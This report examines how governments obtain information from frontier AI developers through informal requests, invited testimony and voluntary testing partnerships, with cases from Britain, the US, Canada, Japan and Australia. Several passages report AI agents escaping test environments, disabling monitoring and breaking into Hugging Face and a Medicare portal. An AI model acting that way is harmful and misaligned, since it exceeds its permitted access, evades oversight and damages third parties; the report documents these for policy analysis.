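# Informal information sharing between governments and frontier AI developers: requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships

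## What is informal information sharing, and why do governments depend on it?

In AI policy, informal information sharing means that a government asks a company about an advanced AI system the company has built, and the company chooses to answer. The companies involved are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer might send a ministry its safety test results, answer a legislator's questions at a hearing, or let government scientists examine a model before its release. No law penalises a developer for declining. The American and British governments have learned much of what they know about the strongest models this way.

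In other industries, such as car manufacturing, a government can test products itself. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside and publishes the results, a comparison that appears in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The agency can do this because it can obtain the cars. An unreleased AI model is stored on servers that its developer controls, so nobody outside can run it without the developer's permission.

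### What the developer knows

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, drew up a long list of what developers could tell governments. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list comes partly from people close to such information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, took the earlier stage, before a model exists, and matched each item to something a government could do with it. Between them they cover most of the gap:

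- Capabilities of unreleased models. Can the model find flaws in software, help someone build a biological weapon, or deceive the people who supervise it? A government that knew could order further tests, or prepare its cyber defences and police before the release.
- Test results, including those of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These bear on whether the safeguards are good enough. A bare score helps little, and Kolt and colleagues would have developers hand over the underlying code and data too.
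- Internal use. A company can put a model to work on its own research before any customer sees it. A government that watches only for launch dates will then be late, and knowing about internal use would tell it whether to act now.
- Training plans: start and end dates, computing power, data, the location of the machines. A testing institute could use the dates to have staff free when training ends. If the data include biological sequences, that is a reason to check for dangerous biological skills.
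- Security breaches, above all theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief needs in order to run it. A national cyber agency would want to know whom to help and who might now hold the model.
- Near misses, meaning harms that almost happened. They could prompt a new safety standard before an accident does. Public databases of AI incidents record harms from systems already in use and mostly miss these.

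Belfield adds that governments have reason to want several of these figures at once, because each can be checked against the others. Scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the computing power and data behind it, imply that the length of a training run, its computing power, its data and the expected capability should be consistent. If a company reports all four and they are inconsistent, the government knows what to ask next.

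Governments can learn more about a model once it is released, but they still know less than its developer. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments have very little information about who uses AI systems and for what. The firm that hosts a model could count its use by industry, and those counts might show that hospitals or power companies depend heavily on one system. Without those counts, a government has to rely on surveys.

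The European Union and some American states have begun to require developers to share information by law, but a legislature has to know what to require. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which most current systems run). Stein and colleagues make the general point that requests work when the government already knows enough to know what to ask for. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, reviewed the American and EU mandates of the time for Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found it still unsettled how much developers had to report before deployment, and in what detail. Governments therefore need some information before they can write the rules that would get them more, and they can start by asking developers for it informally.

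### Three ways to ask, and two ways to demand

An informal channel is any way for a government to get information that a company can decline to give without legal penalty. Three such channels matter most. In an informal request, an official asks a company a question by letter, call, meeting or questionnaire, without using a legal power. Invited testimony is evidence a witness gives to a legislature or inquiry by invitation rather than under a summons. A voluntary partnership is a standing agreement under which a company gives a public body information or access to its models, and may withdraw.

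Governments can also use the law to obtain information. A mandate legally requires every company in its scope to provide specified information, with a penalty for those that don't. A compulsory power, such as a subpoena, lets a public body demand particular information from a particular company. The table gives the usual case for each.

| Route | Who asks | What the company risks by refusing | Who sees the answer | How fast it arrives |
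|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | A minister, official or agency | No legal penalty; a worse relationship, perhaps a tougher demand later | The office that asked, unless it publishes the reply | Hours to weeks |
| Invited testimony | A legislative committee or an inquiry | No legal penalty; bad publicity, and a summons if the body can issue one | Usually the public | Weeks, on the committee's timetable |
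| Voluntary partnership | A public body with technical staff | No legal penalty; loss of the partner's testing and advice | The partner body and agencies that work with it | Months to negotiate, then quickly for each model |
| Mandate | The law itself, through a regulator | A fine or other penalty | The regulator, sometimes the public | Often years to enact, then by fixed deadlines |
| Compulsory power | A regulator, committee or court | Court enforcement or a penalty | The body that made the demand, sometimes a court | Weeks, or far longer if the company fights |

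### Voluntary does not mean unstructured

Information sharing can be voluntary and still follow terms settled in advance, covering what a company will hand over, to whom and under what protection. British payment firms, for example, regularly send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics, which Stein and colleagues offer as a model of voluntary cooperation for AI. A request with no such structure, such as a phone call from a minister, may still be very hard to refuse for a company that sells to the government or expects it to regulate soon.

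A government demand can also be legally binding without having much structure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline within days of its launch. Schneider (2026) reported in *Emergency Pod* that the apparent triggers were a worry about a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic could not refuse the letter as it could a request, but no outsider could have predicted it from a published rule.

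The distinction was at the centre of an American argument that spring. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) defended a draft executive order that would have set up voluntary review of new models before release. Opponents feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. The paper accepts that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one, but argues that without a settled process the government still gets access, through back channels and on terms that officials invent case by case. The Fable letter, a few weeks later, fits that description fairly well. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) called the government's conduct in those weeks ad hoc and without any clear standard. But a voluntary framework would not have removed the Commerce Department's power over exports, so the episode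 is better evidence that the government lacked a settled process than that a voluntary framework would have solved the problem.

### From the 2023 promises to the turn of 2026

Two government bodies do much of the testing of frontier models. One is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The other is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget according to ABC News.

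The present arrangements go back to July 2023, when the White House secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. The companies promised, among other things, to publish reports on the capabilities of significant new models. That autumn the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It also asked several leading companies for details of their safety practices, which it published. Some developers promised the government early or priority access to models for safety research.

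The United States also briefly tried to require disclosure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make developers report red-team results for the largest models, initially those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to share details they could not make public with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate", which leaves much to each company's discretion. Pistillo and Stix found that none of the main voluntary codes before Seoul required companies to share information about dangerous capabilities before deployment. Access to unreleased models came from separate agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the US AI Safety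 Institute in 2024.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Trump administration changed the institute's name and rhetoric more than its work. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements by then, so all five companies were taking part, though the centre had no permanent basis in law.

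On 21 May the White House cancelled the signing of the draft order about three hours before the ceremony, after a former White House AI adviser telephoned the president. Less than two weeks later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late September Trump added a voluntary safety pact with leading companies.

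By 8 November, the Associated Press (AP) reported, CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The centre still invited comment on a draft document on 24 November, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the draft offered guidance on how to run tests rather than test results. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.)

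### Could an unreleased model carry out a serious cyberattack?

Suppose that a government hears of a powerful new model, some weeks from release, and wants an answer to that question.

An official could write to the developer. Kolt and colleagues suggest asking for the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) and any evidence that the model can discover and exploit software flaws, write malware or copy itself to other machines. A cooperative company might reply within days. But the reply would rest on the company's own tests, and the official could not tell from a summary such as "no serious capability found" how thorough those tests were. The company could also stop answering if the official asked again.

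A legislative committee could invite the chief executive to testify. The answer would be on the record, so legislators could compare it with what the model later did. But it would probably be vague, because a precise public account of what the model can break into would help attackers. That gives a responsible witness a good reason to hold back, which an evasive witness could use as an excuse. A closed session would help keep the details secret but would leave no public record.

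Under a voluntary partnership, government evaluators can try the attack themselves, in simulation. According to CAISI, developers frequently supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which helps because a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can also ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber skills pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises this arrangement. Of the three channels, voluntary partnerships give the government the best evidence, since its own staff run the tests, but they depend on developers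 supplying their models, which the order does not require.

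## How does an informal request for information work?

In an informal request, the government chooses who asks, the form and scope of the request, and the requested deadline. The company decides who replies and how much to say, and the government can then ask again.

### Who asks, and in what form

An informal request may come from a minister, an agency official or an individual legislator, and a company has different reasons to answer each. A minister can propose legislation if the answer is poor. Agency staff have less public influence, but they may know more about the technology, and the company will probably have to deal with them again. A US agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions must first get the questions cleared under federal paperwork rules. A member of the US Congress acting alone cannot issue a subpoena and so relies mostly on publicity.

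Requests often start with a phone call. In July 2024, aides to Senator Charles Grassley, then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, spoke to OpenAI's staff twice and asked for records. Whistleblowers had complained that OpenAI's employment agreements kept staff from reporting concerns to regulators. On 1 August Grassley (2024) followed up with a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with three numbered questions, a two-week deadline, and an aide's name and telephone number. A call is a quick way to find out what records exist, but a letter documents the question, and once the letter is public anyone can check the reply against it.

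Stein and colleagues consider voluntary requests lighter and more flexible than mandatory ones. They also warn of selection bias, because voluntary requests depend on goodwill and a government may learn most about the companies it gets on with best.

### A vague question and a precise one

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose that a legislator wants to know whether anything similar had happened before. Here are two ways to ask:

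- How does OpenAI keep its models contained during testing?
- How many times have these models, or others in the same family, reached the internet from a test or training environment without permission?

OpenAI could answer the first question with a page of true statements about its layered safeguards and commitment to safety, and the legislator would still not know whether a model had escaped before. The answer to the second question is a number, so the legislator can check it against later disclosures, and everyone can see if OpenAI leaves it out.

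The second question is close to one that OpenAI actually received. On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members of Congress sent the company 23 questions, which Representative Casar's office (2026) published. OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to the follow-up letter from Casar (2026), OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe them or say how many there were. This is Casar's account, and he was plainly annoyed. Still, a legislator can learn from such a footnote that there were earlier activities to ask about.

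Precise questions tend to specify an event, a period and a unit. Grassley asked how many requests OpenAI employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had permitted each disclosure. Stein and colleagues drew up similar items for governments to request about AI in everyday use, such as the volume of a model's use by standard industry code, or the minutes per month a model's host was unavailable. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, because a count of use by industry would show competitors gaps in the market.

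Asking specific questions requires some prior knowledge. The members of Congress could ask about monitoring systems disconnected in earlier tests because Reuters had reported such cases. They could ask about "a few accounts" that other evaluations had accessed because OpenAI had used that phrase in an update. In their last question, they partly got around the need for prior knowledge by asking OpenAI to list what it still did not know about the incident.

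### Deadlines, replies and follow-up

American legislators usually give a company two or three weeks to reply. The deadline has no legal force, and OpenAI answered Casar's first letter a week late. Companies can also reply quickly, as when Senator Mark Warner wrote to OpenAI on 14 May 2024 about deceptive uses of AI in elections and Makanju (2024) replied for the company on 29 May.

Legislators tend to address the chief executive and get a reply from someone in policy or strategy. At OpenAI, for example, Anna Makanju held such a role as vice-president of global affairs. These staff may not have seen the tests in question, and they write expecting the letter to end up in the newspapers. This is a reasonable way for a company to handle letters, but an official who wants to know what surprised the engineers will probably need to speak to one of them.

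A numbered list makes follow-up easier because the asker can check which questions the company answered. Two days after OpenAI's reply, Casar sent nine points that he considered unanswered, with a new deadline of 15 September. They included how OpenAI had classified the models' capabilities before the test and whether it had told any government agency about the incident. OpenAI had referred him to a blog post, a conference talk and technical reports, and to outside investigations by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Casar still wanted the logs, and he objected that OpenAI had chosen the investigators, given them six days of supervised access and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July.

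The requester can also call a meeting, publish the correspondence or propose a law, and some requests end in formal investigations. Stein and colleagues describe a less adversarial routine, in which a government requests one data point, analyses it, judges whether it was useful and uses the result to choose its next request. This routine suits statistics on AI use better than incidents over which the company may be sued.

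### The British request before Bletchley

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to outline their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced on 27 October that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published answers. UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes these six companies and Inflection, a smaller developer that was added late. It also sets out the nine areas that the request covered, including model testing, the security of model weights and sharing information with governments.

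The government got an answer from every leading developer it had asked, in about a month and without a law. The answers themselves were uneven. A group of 15 researchers scored the first six against 42 practices that the government had just recommended, giving each company two points for a practice it clearly met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, reported these totals:

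| Company | Share of possible points |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

The largest gap was in what the government called responsible capability scaling, a plan that states in advance which dangerous capabilities would make a company slow down or pause. Only Anthropic had published such a plan. OpenAI was still writing its own, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished document. None of the six companies did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, even though the request was meant to increase openness. None met the recommended practice on preparing for worst-case misuse, which included being able to withdraw a model quickly.

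Companies may have lost some points because of how the government asked its questions. It published its 42 practices on the same day as the companies' answers, so a company may have left something out because nobody had asked for it in that detail. Anthropic lost points on data controls because it seems to have taken the heading to mean only users' data, when the government also meant training data, a misunderstanding that a phone call could have cleared up. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that its wording was too vague to separate good from bad.

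The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, was harsher. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares judged none of the policies close to adequate. Given what MIRI wants, almost any policy short of stopping would have failed. But Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same article, thought they meant little without the companies' track records, and that point doesn't depend on MIRI's view of the risk. For example, one company offered at most $15,000 to people who report flaws in its systems, another offered $20,000, and a third might give no figure. A reader can't tell from these answers whether the difference matters, or whether the third company pays more or less than the others.

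That seems right. The government asked for policies and received them, and the scores do not measure whether the companies followed them. The request may still have helped make such documents normal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so after it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes all five. But companies had promised at Seoul to publish such frameworks, so it is hard to say how much the British request contributed.

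### The senators' letter to OpenAI

On 22 July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman after press reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) published, they asked twelve questions and set a deadline of 13 August. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July.

The clearest result concerned non-disparagement agreements, under which employees promise not to criticise the company. The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce them against current or former staff. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that Kwon confirmed this, except for agreements that bound both sides. The question could be answered yes or no, and the senators obtained a commitment that a former employee could later cite to the company.

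The senators learned less about computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured by then to safety work. The senators asked whether it planned to honour the promise. If so, they wanted it to describe its steps, and if not, to state the percentage it was actually devoting to safety research. OpenAI said yes, so it did not have to give a figure. It also said the promise covered resources already secured in July 2023, spread over several years and over safety work across the company. A company that kept buying computing power could keep that promise while using a much smaller share of its current total for safety. It would have been harder for OpenAI to answer with just a yes if the senators had asked what share of its computing power went to safety research in the previous quarter.

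OpenAI also answered a related question in place of one the senators had asked. They asked whether it would remove provisions that could punish outspoken employees, such as the power to keep them from selling their shares in private sales. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but a former employee can own shares and still have no chance to sell them.

In its reply, OpenAI did not directly answer whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, or whether it would commit to giving government agencies its next major model for testing before release. OpenAI settled the testing question later that year in its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. Either answer to the question about employees would have been uncomfortable, because a yes would have invited more questions and a no would have been risky if a whistleblower knew otherwise.

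### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters' *Canada to press OpenAI safety officials in wake of school shooting* (2026). Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over posts that included scenarios of gun violence, and had not told the police, though employees had considered it.

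Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, contacted OpenAI that weekend. INsauga's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026) reported that he wanted the company's senior safety staff to explain its protocols and how it decides which cases to pass to the police. He would not say whether he planned to regulate chatbots, but said he had not ruled anything out. The press called this a summons, though Solomon's statement described a meeting held at his request. OpenAI came to Ottawa on Tuesday 24 February.

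Solomon said after the meeting that the company had brought no "substantial new safety measures", though it promised to return with more concrete proposals, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave much more detail in a three-page letter. An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had decided that it showed no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, to allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time, and would have referred this account under the new criteria. OpenAI found a second account, which the suspect had opened despite the ban, only after the suspect's name became public.

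Canada had these specific facts, some of which embarrassed the company, within a week of first asking, far sooner than it could have passed a law. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. On 4 March Solomon held a video call with Altman, who agreed to provide a report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders. Solomon said he would also ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

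O'Leary's letter did not describe what the suspect had written, so ministers could not use it to judge whether the reviewers' decision had been reasonable. It also omitted how many accounts OpenAI bans for violent content and how many of those it refers. With those figures, Canada could have judged whether Tumbler Ridge was a rare miss or a sign that the threshold was far too high.

The case was also unusually favourable to informal requests because eight people had died, Canadian newspapers were covering the story widely and four ministers were asking. A civil servant might not have known to ask the same question in January, and one who did would probably have received only a description of OpenAI's usage policies.

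### Interviewing the researchers

All three governments learned what the company as a whole was willing to say officially. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that officials talk to the people who build the models. An American agency, perhaps the AI Safety Institute or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would regularly interview employees of frontier developers, as other agencies do in nuclear security and aviation.

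The interviews are meant to give early warning. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer's newest system speeds up its AI research about tenfold, and some employees fear that the company will let the system do dangerous research on its own. They could alert the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. An official who already spoke to them every few months might hear of their concern before anyone filed a formal report. The questions could also be more open-ended than those in a letter. For example, an official could ask "What surprised you this quarter?", which is a good question for a researcher but not for a policy executive.

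Companies and academics also use interviews to gather information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a statement in the chipmaker NVIDIA's safety framework that interviews with its engineering teams bring out developers' intuitions and early signs of risk. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics interviewed current and former research scientists from frontier developers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would decide on deployment and where regulators might draw red lines. So some researchers will discuss these subjects with outsiders, at least when promised anonymity.

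A government would find that promise harder to make. If the agency arranges interviews through the company, the company knows who is interviewed and may choose them. If the agency approaches employees privately, it comes close to recruiting whistleblowers, and the employees may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. Grassley and the five senators asked OpenAI about such agreements in the summer of 2024. Regular interviews would therefore work much better where employees are clearly free to speak to officials, and a law would protect that freedom more reliably than a company's promise.

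### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's AI promotion act, which parliament passed in May 2025, makes businesses that develop or use AI responsible for cooperating with the government's AI measures. The government can look into cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance and advice, but the act sets no penalty for a company that declines to help.

In practice this means administrative guidance, a long-established Japanese practice in which a ministry asks a company to do something and the company usually agrees. Japanese administrative law treats this guidance as voluntary and forbids officials to retaliate against those who decline. A question to a developer under the act is therefore still an informal request. But the official can cite a statute, so a company that refuses has to explain why it is ignoring a responsibility that parliament gave it.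 This may put heavy pressure on a Japanese firm that deals with the same ministry every year, but less on an American developer with a small office in Tokyo.

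## What do governments learn from invited testimony?

A witness at a hearing has seconds to answer, usually on camera, while a company replying to a letter can take weeks and have lawyers check every line. The next questioner can also return to whatever the witness avoided. In September 2024 an Australian Senate committee asked Meta's privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, whether the company had trained its AI on Australians' posts going back to 2007. She denied it, and in a letter Meta could have stopped there. Another senator then put it to her that Meta had taken the text and photos of every public post since 2007, unless the user had since made the post private, and she agreed.

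Politicians can also overstate what a witness admitted. ChannelNews' *Amazon, Meta And Google “Exploiting” Oz User’s Data To Train AI* quoted the committee's chair as saying that Meta had scraped every Australian Facebook and Instagram profile, though Claybaugh's admission covered only public posts. The transcript is therefore a more reliable record of what a witness conceded than a politician's summary.

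### How an appearance comes about

A committee chooses a subject, and its staff approach the companies they want to hear from. In the US Congress, the majority party controls this step. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that members of the minority cannot convene a hearing or compel a witness. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Casar and other Democrats therefore had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange for the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath.

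The committee and the company then negotiate over who will appear, when, and on what subjects. Committees tend to want the chief executive. A company may instead offer someone who knows the subject better or who will attract less press attention, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason led to the choice. The company may also ask to leave out matters that are before a court, or to discuss security details only in private.

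The witness usually sends a written statement in advance, which the committee publishes. American witnesses summarise theirs aloud, typically in five minutes, and House members then question them for about five minutes each. A British select committee has fewer members (the Commons business committee has 11) and they divide the topics among themselves, so one member can stay on a point for longer. Afterwards, American members can send written "questions for the record", and British committees write follow-up letters. The written answers are often more precise than the oral ones because the witness has had time to ask the engineers, though the lawyers have also had time to read them.

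The committee then publishes a transcript and sometimes a report. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists its witnesses and the written evidence the committee published, so a reader can trace a conclusion to whoever supplied the facts.

Not all of this has to happen in public:

| Format | How it works | What it gains | What it loses |
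|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | An open session with a published transcript | Anyone can check the answers later | Witnesses hold back security details and trade secrets; members may play to the cameras |
| Private session | A formal session without the public; the committee keeps a transcript and may publish parts of it | Witnesses can discuss sensitive details, and the rules against false evidence still apply | Outside experts cannot spot mistakes |
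| Closed briefing | An informal meeting, often with no transcript | It is quick to arrange, and engineers can join | Participants may later disagree about what the company said |

### What the law requires of a witness

If a company turns down an invitation, a US congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and a person who defies it risks prosecution for contempt of Congress and up to a year in prison. In practice, the full House or Senate first votes to refer the case, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, so the threat is much weaker when the administration sides with the witness.

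An invited witness who appears has to tell the truth. Many committees put witnesses under oath, and lying under oath is perjury. Even without an oath, knowingly making a materially false statement in a committee's investigation or review is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to this crime in 2018 over a written statement to two committees. The law against such statements probably does not cover a reply to members of Congress acting on their own, such as OpenAI's reply to Casar. The duty to tell the truth gives testimony an advantage over an informal request, but a limited one, because a witness can be evasive without saying anything false.

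British select committees have wide formal powers, but the penalties for defying them are weak. The House of Commons lets them "send for persons, papers and records". If a witness declines an invitation, a committee can order them to attend, and refusing may be contempt of the House. But the House has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. When Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to give evidence to a committee, the House found him in contempt in 2019 and admonished him. Committees can also take evidence on oath, which makes lying perjury, but they rarely do. Misleading a committee when not on oath is also contempt, with the same weak penalties. Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from lawsuits over what they tell a committee, which may help a nervous employee speak.

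A summons is weaker still against someone who lives abroad. In 2018 a UK Commons committee repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to testify about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He testified to the US Congress that April but sent his chief technology officer to London, and the committee complained that the officer had left some 40 points unanswered. In November legislators from nine countries met in London and questioned another Facebook executive in Zuckerberg's absence. The following May a Canadian committee summoned Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, to Ottawa, but neither came. The committee voted to summon them again if they ever entered Canada, and neither suffered any legal penalty.

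Zuckerberg lost some goodwill in two countries but kept his freedom to choose where he testified. The heads of AI companies can weigh the same trade-off, and two of them had to do so in September 2026.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. Five months later a minister tabled almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* put together most of this timeline:

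- 18 June, or early on 19 June in eastern Australia: the agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team, reviewing old test and training runs, has documented the incident.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there notices the email for almost 36 hours.
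- 15 September: the agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.
- 24 September: Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, makes it public.

An Australian Senate committee already examining AI and data centres then asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, to appear on 1 October. Its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, objected that the matter could not all be handled "behind closed doors", as Stan reported in *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (2026). Neither attended, though Anthropic asked for another date. OpenAI said the invitation came too late, and a person familiar with the matter gave the same reason for Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on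 October 1* (2026). That explanation is plausible, since the invitation came only days before the hearing.

OpenAI instead sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to a different committee in Sydney on 6 October. Parliament had set up this Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before anyone in the Australian government knew of the breach, so its remit was broad. *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz, mentions national security, productivity and living standards, and the hearings also had to cover copyright. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to appear there as well. Stan's *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reported that this committee had never asked him, which suggests that the two invitations have been confused.

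### What Kwon conceded

Kwon began with an apology, which was not news because SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) had reported one a week earlier. He then told the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said its staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter, so they had written to technical staff instead of calling a minister, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. That may be the most useful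 concession of the day, because it means the government could not have relied on its own monitoring.

Kwon said OpenAI knew of no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, which covered at least five federal and state sites. He supported a legal duty to report such incidents, as did Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, at the hearing. Orr said Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding any unauthorised access to Australian government systems, and that it would report any such case within days.

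### What the hearing added to the written notice

The notice of 10 September was more informative than the testimony about what the agent had done. It told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials. The notice also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Kwon told the public little more about the method than that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".

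Kwon also told the committee much that a security notice would not normally cover, including why OpenAI had waited and that it now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. He said the alarm had enabled OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours the week before. He also said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

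He also said that the share of OpenAI's computing power that went to improving alignment (making models do what their developers intend) had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". He had given no such figure in his 2024 reply to the five American senators. The Australian committee got a more specific answer than the senators did, although nobody can check the number without knowing which work OpenAI counts as alignment.

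The testimony did not cover how the government had handled OpenAI's email, which Kwon was poorly placed to describe. The documents tabled on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, showed that news of the breach had taken nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. A committee that had questioned only the company would have blamed OpenAI for the whole delay, when part of it was the government's.

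Officials also got information in private. Australia's cyber intelligence agency contacted OpenAI on 16 September and helped schedule a call with its security team in San Francisco, and Services Australia spoke to the company several times on 19 September. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Albanese raised his "extreme concern" with Altman directly. Those calls were probably better than a hearing for asking how the attack had worked, but officials could also use them to keep the matter quiet. The security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement", and a briefing for the minister described the breach as "low impact".

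### What the inquiry has done since

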